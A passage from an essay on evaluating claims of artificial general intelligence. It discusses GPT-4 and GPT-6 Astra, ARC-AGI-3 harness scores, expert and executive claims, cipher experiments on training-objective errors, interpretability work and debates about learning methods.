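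"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also compares GPT-4 with ChatGPT. This helps because both systems had much of what might make an observer too generous, such as fluent prose and a confident tone. When asked to stack a set of objects, GPT-4 gave a workable arrangement while ChatGPT put eggs on a nail, and fluency could not explain that difference. The paper is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 was a broad improvement on its predecessor. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was generally intelligent, because a system without general intelligence could also have improved across many subjects by training on more text about them.

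Later models overcame several of the failures. The team had wondered whether progress would require moving beyond next-word prediction. Developers kept it but trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which is roughly what had corrected GPT-4's arithmetic. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better at planning problems in 2024, and by 2026 GPT-6 Astra was writing ordered, multi-step plans for games it had never played. The team was right that the model's breadth mattered and right about its immediate weaknesses.

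False statements and memory have been harder to fix. The testing firm Artificial Analysis still recorded a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on its knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Memory still depends heavily on the harness. If Demski is right that an impressive model can be better evidence about its successors than about itself, these later successes support the team's optimism but don't show that GPT-4 was already an early AGI.

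### Astra and the announcement of an era

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Brockman also said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI.

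It was not clear which definition he had in mind. Franzen measures the claim against the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A model could meet either definition without meeting the other.

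Brockman had been more cautious earlier in the year. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI to remain uneven, with some surprisingly weak areas. If something in Astra persuaded him that the rest had arrived, he did not identify it publicly. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* reports that, a few days after the launch, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning, but left open whether people should date it from Astra, the model before it or the one after. Since his statement would be equally true of any of the three, it cannot depend much on anything he had observed in Astra.

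In a social media post on 6 September, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, reports that Huang also noted in the post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA processors and that another 400,000 were on the way. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

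He had at least explained what he meant on the earlier occasion. R&D World reports that he was thinking of an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building NVIDIA. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he called the term AGI effectively meaningless between the two occasions. Huang's claim that AGI had arrived therefore provides very little information about Astra on its own, especially as he did not describe anything he had done with the system.

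People outside OpenAI who had worked with the model gave more specific reports. Niko Grupen, who leads applied research at the legal AI company Harvey, said that Astra approached legal work as a discerning lawyer would. He said it distinguished documents from established records and pointed out unsupported assumptions. This is an expert impression, and another lawyer could check it by giving the model a file with known gaps. But it appeared in OpenAI's own announcement, and it concerns only legal work, one of the many kinds of task that general intelligence would have to cover.

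The same announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" and a meaningful step change, both in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently it learned to do so. The foundation explicitly declined to say that Astra was AGI, so his praise was not an endorsement of Brockman's claim.

### Two scores for one model

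The foundation had tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, using games that are not on its public website. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The foundation's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve each game, and it can write notes to carry forward from one move to the next. It has to work out again anything it leaves out of its notes. The provider adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other condenses the record of a long game. The same two features had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games.

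ARC Prize published results for every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning effort mostly helped Astra in the standard harness, although it did better with none than with a little, and effort hardly mattered with the adapter. With reasoning switched off, the lowest setting, Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the adapter than its best result in the standard harness. There should have been little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve at that setting, so much of the improvement may have come from how the adapter handles the record of earlier moves. ARC Prize did not test these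 two features separately.

The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 against about $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did the same, and says the comparison is misleading because Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score but well short of perfect.

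Both of Astra's scores are genuine, and ARC Prize treats them as measuring different things. The standard harness measures how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapter measures what Astra can do with the support its maker intended. There is a good argument for giving the adapter result more weight, since a person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what she was just thinking, and nobody would test her intelligence by erasing her thoughts after every move. Any developer can also use the same features through OpenAI's interface.

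On the other hand, the model and its harness produced the high score together, and other models may gain as much from a good harness. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to completing every level. If nearly perfect play showed that Astra was AGI, it would be hard to deny that Claude Opus 5 was too, though few people had proposed that it was.

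### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

The foundation was clearly impressed. It had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who finished each level as its human baseline. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed about half as many moves as this baseline on average. Before launching the benchmark, the foundation had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even when they solved the games. It found instead that once a leading model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. This contradicted the testers' prediction, so it should have changed their minds more than an expected success would have.

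They also watched how Astra played. In its notes, the model invented a shorthand for where objects were, how they behaved and what actions to take in what order. In a separate trial that let it run its own code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no such tools. These are impressions, since nobody scored the notes or programs, but the observers could quote them and connect them to a measured result.

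Even so, ARC Prize gives two reasons for not calling Astra AGI. First, its definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, and the games test only a small part of that range. Second, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. Someone starting a business or investigating a disease has none of these advantages. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise the standard after Astra met it.

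The other reason is that the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, keeping whatever notes it needs, and Astra did not do this. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open whether Astra is AGI.

### What other critics said

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called the model "pretty impressive" and took some credit for it. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra's shorthand looked to him like one. But he thought the crucial question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained, as he had in 2023, that outsiders knew little about how the system worked. He called his verdict very tentative.

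Marcus was harsher about Huang, who in his view had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today quotes Marcus as calling the declaration an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus's own standard came from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on whether AI would accomplish ten tasks they had drawn up. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he estimated that Astra might satisfy one or two of the ten.

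Marcus committed to those criteria nearly two years before Astra appeared, so he could not have chosen them to exclude it. Neither Brockman nor Huang made a comparable commitment. Other people may still reasonably reject the criteria, which are no more official than OpenAI's definition.

Tests of office work bear more directly on the charter's definition of AGI than puzzle games do, and Astra's results were mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. It scored 41.4% on a test of automating business processes. But Live Science reports that Astra dropped well below its predecessor in Artificial Analysis's rankings for workplace tasks across 44 occupations. It also did worse in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. If AGI means outperforming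 people at most paid work, these results weaken the claim that Astra has achieved it.

Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to The Next Web, the firm has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private tests to make the scores harder to game, so these figures apply only to the earlier version.

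The Next Web reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that five of the company's own results had changed after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate on OpenAI's internal test, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two AI researchers at Stanford, accused the company of "benchmaxxing", or repeating tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that developers are often still adjusting models and harnesses in the last hours before a launch.

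An advance copy for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published version gave a higher figure. The lower figure matches the adapter result at maximum effort, and the higher one matches the result at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of the six results. The difference is trivial here, but a reader who saw only the final number would not have known there were six to choose from.

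### When experts were to decide

For about six months, expert judgement of AGI had a formal role in a contract worth many billions of dollars. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and their agreement gave it commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts to find one. OpenAI's charter defined AGI but gave no procedure for applying the definition. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information later described, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

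In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by the company that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 regardless, and would cover models built after AGI.

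A verdict that OpenAI had built AGI could have greatly helped OpenAI and greatly hurt Microsoft, so it made sense to leave the decision to outsiders. But in its announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or explain how they would decide. Experts who fully agreed about what a model could do might still have disagreed about whether it was AGI, as they did over GPT-4. Unless the contract settled that question, the verdict might have depended largely on who was on the panel.

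OpenAI and Microsoft have almost certainly dropped the panel. In February 2026, they said that their definition of AGI and their process for recognising it had not changed. But two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

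Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Microsoft's mentions the panel. Willison infers from the new wording that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, is more explicit and reports that there is no longer an independent panel, or any obligation on OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI. It therefore seems that nobody was required to check Brockman's claim when he welcomed the AGI era in September.

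### How the two cases compare

In both cases, the developer decided who could see the model early. Bubeck's team had privileged access to GPT-4, and the public later received a different version. With Astra, ARC Prize ran its own games and published the unflattering score beside the flattering one, which is an improvement. But Marcus complained that enthusiasts had again been given an early look while sceptics had not, and that early enthusiasm often fades once more people have tried a model. Some of Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities were also blocked in the versions customers received, so they again could not examine everything OpenAI's staff had seen.

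The Microsoft team chose tasks freely and covered a wide range of subjects, but didn't decide beforehand what would count as success. ARC Prize set its games, human baseline and scoring rule before Astra existed, but they covered only one kind of problem. Each approach makes up for a weakness in the other. An expert could combine them by exploring a model freely, writing down the abilities she thinks she has found, and then having someone else test them on new examples with a fixed scoring rule. Neither the Microsoft team nor Astra's admirers at OpenAI and NVIDIA arranged such a test.

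*Sparks*, the older of the two papers, is much better at reporting failures and includes plenty of evidence against its own conclusion. ARC Prize also published every score and explained what its games leave out. Brockman and Huang reported no tests, and therefore no failures. Their statements may reflect long experience with the model, or in Huang's case with the industry, but a listener cannot tell whether they express informed judgement or enthusiasm.

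Everyone who praised these models most highly had money at stake, though the incentives were not always simple. Microsoft benefited from excitement about GPT-4, but under its agreement with OpenAI it would have lost valuable rights if full AGI arrived, so an "incomplete" AGI was arguably most convenient for it. Huang sells the processors that OpenAI uses to train its models, and Brockman helps run the company that sells Astra. ARC Prize is a non-profit, but it benefits from attention to its benchmark.

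A favourable report is weaker evidence when the speaker has a financial interest in the system, though it may still be true. For the same reason, statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Marcus has built much of his reputation on doubting language models and has a bet that depends on their failing, so when he calls Astra impressive, that should count for more than the same praise from Brockman. But Marcus also has some interest in praising Astra, because he thinks it vindicates his own theory of how to build AI.

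## Experts who study how a system learns

The secrecy that Marcus complained about matters because someone who knows how a system learned can estimate how likely it was to succeed without general intelligence, while a user has to guess.

### What a researcher can examine

The training objective is the score that the learning procedure improves. For most of a language model's training, this score depends on how well the model predicts the next word. As McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, a model that learns what tends to follow "In summary" learns something about summarising, and one that learns what follows "17 + 34 =" learns some arithmetic. We should therefore expect a good predictor of text to write good summaries, whether or not it is generally intelligent. A researcher can make a similar allowance for later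 training, since an olympiad medal shows less about a model's other abilities if the laboratory also rewarded it for solving competition problems.

A model's training data shows which of its successes could come from memory or close imitation. Few developers publish this data, so outside researchers use large public collections of web text as stand-ins and count how often a task appears in them. A model that does well on a task with almost no examples in its training data must be applying something it learned from other material.

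The amount of data a system needed to learn a skill also matters. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation between Narayanan and Mitchell, Mitchell says that ChatGPT reportedly trained on 5,000 times more words than a ten-year-old has encountered. Writing a clear paragraph therefore shows that a child can learn a great deal from relatively little data, but it doesn't show this about a chatbot.

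Most chatbots also stop learning, in one important sense, when their training ends. Mitchell points out that each conversation starts afresh unless the system can use a lasting record. Suppose a user invents a card game, explains the rules to a chatbot and finds that it plays well. Applying rules given in the conversation is a real ability, but the next day the chatbot may have no record of the game. A person who played as well would probably remember it and improve. Some harnesses keep notes for the model, so a researcher has to find out whether an improvement comes from the notes or from a change in the model itself.

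Finally, a researcher can look at the network's internal workings. Mitchell compares this to neuroscience, where scientists put probes into a brain, and compares behavioural testing to psychology. Probes can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, Block's imaginary machine could match a person's conversation word for word, but inspecting its insides would show that it uses a lookup table.

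### Buying skill

Chollet argues that a system's skill at a task depends on its ability to learn, but also on how much knowledge its makers built in and how much experience they gave it. With unlimited amounts of either, he says, experimenters can give a system any level of skill they like, so skill alone doesn't show how well the system learns.

For example, suppose two programs each solve 90% of a set of puzzles. One practised on a million similar puzzles and the other on twenty, and neither had any other advantage. A user who watches them can't tell them apart. The second is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure, and it would probably need much less practice to master the next kind of puzzle.

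Chollet uses chess to explain why we can judge people by their skills. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned using general abilities that she could have applied to many other things. But a chess program's makers may have given it the skill by a method that is useless for anything else. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

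This also gives him an answer to people who complain that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. He thinks these people mistake the intelligence of the researchers who wrote Deep Blue, the chess program, for a property of the program. On this view, critics who refused to call Deep Blue intelligent had not changed their standard.

The argument is most convincing for narrow systems. The makers of a language model have given it many skills at once, and someone who defines general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do may not care how it got them. Chollet accepts performance as the right measure when people only want the system to do a particular task. He objects to it when a system has to handle situations its makers did not plan for, because they cannot give it a skill in advance without knowing it will be needed.

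Chollet's measure is also hard to apply. Comparing a model's efficiency with a person's requires accounting for what each started with, including what people inherit through evolution. To address this, Chollet designed visual puzzles, the predecessors of the ARC-AGI-3 games, that require as little as possible beyond the knowledge people are born with. The puzzles control for built-in knowledge better than for experience, because a developer can still generate millions of them for practice.

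### Predicting mistakes from the training objective

A researcher who understands how a system learns should be able to predict mistakes that a user would not expect. The best-known attempt to do this is *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the article on next-word prediction. Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it. The title is a reply to the "sparks" that the Microsoft team had seen in GPT-4 a few months earlier.

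McCoy and colleagues took their method from the study of animals and people. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and has to find them again, has a better memory for places than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on stored food. Researchers could have predicted this difference from the problem each bird has to solve. McCoy and colleagues likewise asked what problem a language model has to solve, and what habits from solving it might remain when people use the model for something else.

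They expected a model to favour probable text even when probability should be irrelevant. Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term is the probability of the input if that output is correct, and the second is how common the output is in general. When decoding a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so the first term should be zero for every other message and the second should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will assign several messages some chance of fitting, which gives the more common ones an advantage.

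Some invented figures show how large the advantage can be. Suppose a coded sentence ends "building a bridge of their owl". The model's imperfect grasp of the cipher makes the last three coded letters 50 times more probable if the word is "owl" than if it is "own". But in ordinary text, "own" is 5,000 times more common than "owl" after those words. Combining the two ratios favours "own" by 100 to 1. GPT-4 wrongly answered "own" when McCoy and colleagues gave it such a sentence. They don't claim that the model carries out this calculation, only that its behaviour should look as if it did.

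### The cipher experiments

The main test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Moving every letter back 13 places decodes any message written with this shift.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by replacing some of the words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and very unlikely ones by also shuffling the order ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). They encoded all the sentences by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and asked GPT-4 to decode them. It correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

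They also predicted that a model would do better with ciphers that often appear online. A shift of 13 is common because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers, a shift of three because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of one because it is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with every remaining shift. When it failed, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead, as when it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech.

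GPT-4 could decode Caesar ciphers with shifts of one and three but did poorly with a shift of two. A person who can decode the first two can also decode the third, because she understands the method, so an observer who had tried only shifts of one and three would naturally have credited GPT-4 with the same understanding. McCoy and colleagues knew to try a shift of two because they had thought about the training data.

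The same pattern appeared in a task that didn't involve ciphers. GPT-4 was right 76% of the time when joining the first letters of a list of words, and 3% of the time when joining the second letters. People often make acronyms from first letters and hardly ever from second ones. An inability to spell doesn't explain the models' difficulty, since GPT-4 scored 99.9% on a separate spelling test.

These results have limits. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected the models to struggle with, and they mostly asked for answers without any working, which can greatly reduce accuracy. They claimed only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, and for that they just needed to test the compared tasks in the same way. Performance also did not perfectly match frequency in the training data. GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with 13, although 13 is by far the most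 common in the web text they searched.

McCoy and colleagues later tested three more models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3, still did best with a shift of 13, but it also handled some rare shifts well, which they take as a sign of a more general method of decoding. Like the earlier models, Claude 3 was trained mainly to predict text. Knowing the training objective was therefore more useful for predicting the direction of the errors than for predicting how far a model could go beyond its examples.

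### What happened with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview was a harder test of the theory because OpenAI had also trained it to solve problems step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable cipher messages and 47% of the least probable. It did almost as well on the least probable messages as GPT-4 had done on probable ones, but it was still more accurate when the message was probable.

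With o1-preview, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. It scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made some harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", the model was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. With less probable messages, it was better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12. It also wrote much more hidden working for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, though its accuracy on the two was almost identical.

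McCoy and colleagues say both results fit their approach, since OpenAI had trained the model to reason and had probably also trained it to predict text. This is plausible, but it makes the approach harder to refute. They had thought beforehand that reasoning training might or might not remove the old weaknesses, so neither outcome would have counted heavily against them. Their original predictions about GPT-4 were bolder and are better evidence that studying the training objective works.

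Later tests had mixed results. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, still failed to handle ciphers made from nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded them correctly but repeatedly expressed doubt about its answer because the result made no sense in English. It then failed to encode a text with Caesar's shift of three, despite getting the intermediate steps right. This seems to have been a single attempt, so it shows little about how often the model would fail.

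A much larger study, Dai and Fan's *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), found that the newest models still fail at a simple task. Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Each model counted accurately up to some length and then abruptly lost count, typically at about 50 items. The best model reached 627. In the 77 models they could test with reasoning on and off, reasoning typically made no difference, although it used over 200 times as much text.

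Many of the wrong answers were round numbers or were off by exactly 100. McCoy and colleagues had noticed something similar in GPT-4, which answered 30 when there were 29 letters, and had explained it by how often each number appears in text. But Dai and Fan stress that when all the items look alike, a model can't tie a note about its progress to a particular place in the string. They don't claim that a model needs this skill for long and complicated work. The result is still a useful warning to anyone who forms an impression of a system from hard problems, because few people would think to check whether a system that writes software can count to 700.

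### Looking inside the network

Dai and Fan also examined the internal workings of six models that their developers had published. Past the point where a model lost count, its early layers still contained a rough trace of the number, but the later layers did not turn it into the right answer. A user would see only the wrong answer and might conclude that the model had never kept count.

Other researchers have used internal evidence to study successes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that Anthropic's Claude models use while working out an answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. The last layer's list determines the next word, but people can't directly read the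 earlier lists.

To read them, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a tiny change to the numbers at one layer would affect the final layer, at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand passages of text. The averages form a grid of numbers, J, which converts an activation from the middle of the network, h, into scores for words:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's table for turning the final layer's numbers into a score for each word, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a grid of effects.

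In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" scored highly in the lens. When they replaced the soccer component of the activation with an equal amount of the rugby component, the model answered "Rugby". The lens had therefore detected something that helped cause the answer.

Another experiment is more relevant to reasoning. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and then "seven" in later ones. Neither number was in the question or the sentence. A model that had memorised the answer would not have needed to work out nine first, so this is evidence that it calculated the answer in steps.

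The concepts the lens can read make up only a small part of what happens inside the model. When Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's activation into the part the lens could read and the rest, the readable part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet when they swapped only that part for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

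They compare this readable part to the global workspace, a theory of how the human brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate thought while most of its work goes unnoticed. When they suppressed this part of the model, it could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This supports what many critics of impressions already suspected, that fluent writing alone is poor evidence of reasoning.

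The study does not establish that Claude has general intelligence, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim it does. They show that a model can hold and use intermediate results, but not how many kinds of task it can do this for, or how quickly it learns new ones. Nobody knows whether a system without general intelligence would have a similar workspace, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is approximate and mostly finds concepts that the model can express in a single word or part of a word. The theory they borrow concerns access to information, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, also says the results do not settle that question.

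Anthropic studied its own product, but it also invited outside comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and say that the company's report changed partly in response to their questions. Bubeck's team could not have had this kind of exchange about GPT-4's internals, because it had studied only the model's behaviour.

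Researchers can also misinterpret the words they read out of a network. When a model is under pressure in a test, the lens sometimes shows "panic". This means the activation would tend to make the model write that word. A researcher who takes it to mean more, such as that the model is frightened, is forming an impression, much as a user does.

### Whether present methods contain the necessary ideas

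Experts can agree about how language models learn and still disagree about whether learning that way could lead to general intelligence. In a 2025 debate, Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, meaning good methods for learning and thinking. Evolution produced them through trial and error on an enormous number of designs over a very long time. He thinks human researchers have found only a few, none of them very impressive.

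His main reason is that children and language models get their concepts in different ways. He says that a child works out the concept of a chair largely on her own and then learns to attach the word "chair" to it. Language models, in his view, mostly take over concepts that people have already put into words. He calls the child's kind of learning "originary", even when other people already have the concept. If he is right, a model could use thousands of concepts correctly and still lack the ability that produced them.

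Demski replies that developers keep changing how models learn. A model that only imitates human writing can at best match what people can write in large quantities. In 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had also learned from people's ratings of its answers. This raised the limit, because people can recognise better answers than they can write. In 2024, reasoning models began to learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, so the limit no longer depended entirely on human judgement. Demski expects more changes of this size.

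He also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, which it had never seen. This is a small example of working out a rule, and it counts against the claim that language models can only repeat what people have told them. But the model already knew a great deal about code, so it did much less than a child does in forming the concept of a chair.

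Demski's most important evidence is the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. By his account, they reached roughly the competence of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by adjusting the network's design and repeating the training text more often. This persuaded him that the models' need for huge amounts of data is not a fundamental defect. He adds that larger models generally learn more from the same data.

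The result shows that some of the waste was avoidable, but not that the remaining difference between models and people will disappear, because Demski himself rates GPT-2's writing at about the level of a middle-school pupil, and people who have encountered the same amount of text can do far more than write. It is also unclear whether the same adjustments would help the largest models. Still, a BabyLM model illustrates Chollet's argument well. Almost nobody who chatted with it would be impressed, but it is more intelligent than the original GPT-2 by his measure because it learned much more efficiently.

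Benson-Tilsen could accept all this and still say that learning to write from less text is not the same as learning to form concepts. An audience member at an earlier live debate raised a related objection that Demski could keep proposing a fix for each weakness anyone named without any reason to expect the weaknesses to run out. Demski answered that AI researchers can try again whenever a fix fails. That is a good reason to expect progress, but it doesn't show how many fixes are still needed.

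Demski supplies some of the evidence against his own side. He found that a model explained category theory flawlessly but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly unfamiliar way. Newer models made similar mistakes in proofs, though these were harder to spot. He had not tried the category theory questions on a reasoning model. Knowing how the models learn helped him say what might be wrong with them, but it did not settle whether the problem was deep.

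### When knowing the mechanism misleads

Experts have also reasoned from how a system learns to firm conclusions that later turned out to be wrong. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, however powerful the model became. He thought that no text explained this because it is too obvious to write down. Within about a year, OpenAI's text-trained models were correctly answering what happens to the object.

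By then, a correct answer to that exact question was weak evidence, because a model could have learned it from the interview or the discussion that followed. But models also came to answer many other everyday questions about objects. LeCun was probably right that people seldom state such facts, but he wrongly assumed that a model could learn only what some text states. Stories about trains, trays and spilled drinks all imply that things move with whatever they are resting on, and learning this pattern helps a model predict such stories. His broader view, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, may still be correct.

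Another expert judgment became outdated because the system changed. Mitchell had asked ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant, along with a message that there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot had passed her request to a separate image generator and had no access to the resulting picture. But in the week or so before their conversation, Google and OpenAI had released systems in which the language model made the picture itself. From what he had read, these no longer had the problem. He was right about the old system, but anyone who continued to apply his explanation to ChatGPT would soon have been wrong, because the product kept the same name.

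People can easily mistake a simple description of how a system learns for a list of its limits. Developers train language models to predict words, and natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. Neither fact would lead anyone to expect competence in topology, yet some humans are competent at it. An expert who knows how a system learns may be too quick to assume that this explains every success. She then overestimates how likely the success was without general intelligence, and gives the system too little credit. A user who knows nothing about training is more likely to give it too much.

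McCoy and colleagues largely avoided this trap by making a comparative claim. They predicted that a model would do worse on one task than on another, and they tested both. LeCun predicted that models would never do something, so one generation of better models was enough to refute him. The comparative claim still held for o1-preview, even though its scores were much higher. Such a claim is also more useful to someone judging an impression, because it identifies a second question to ask after the model answers the first one well.

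Knowing how a system learns can also mislead an expert into optimism. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Narayanan thinks forecasts like this come from seeing rapid progress on one measurable part of a job and overlooking the many other parts. Hinton understood very well how a network learns to read a scan, but a radiologist would have known more about the rest of the job.

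## What a demonstration shows and what it hides

Demonstrations can mislead people much as progress in reading scans misled Hinton. The performance is real, but the audience does not see how it was produced or how the system performed on other occasions.

### Unseen cues

In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans became famous in Germany for doing arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. In 1904, a commission that included a zoo director and a circus manager examined the horse and found no trickery. The commission was right that von Osten was not cheating, and Hans could even answer strangers.

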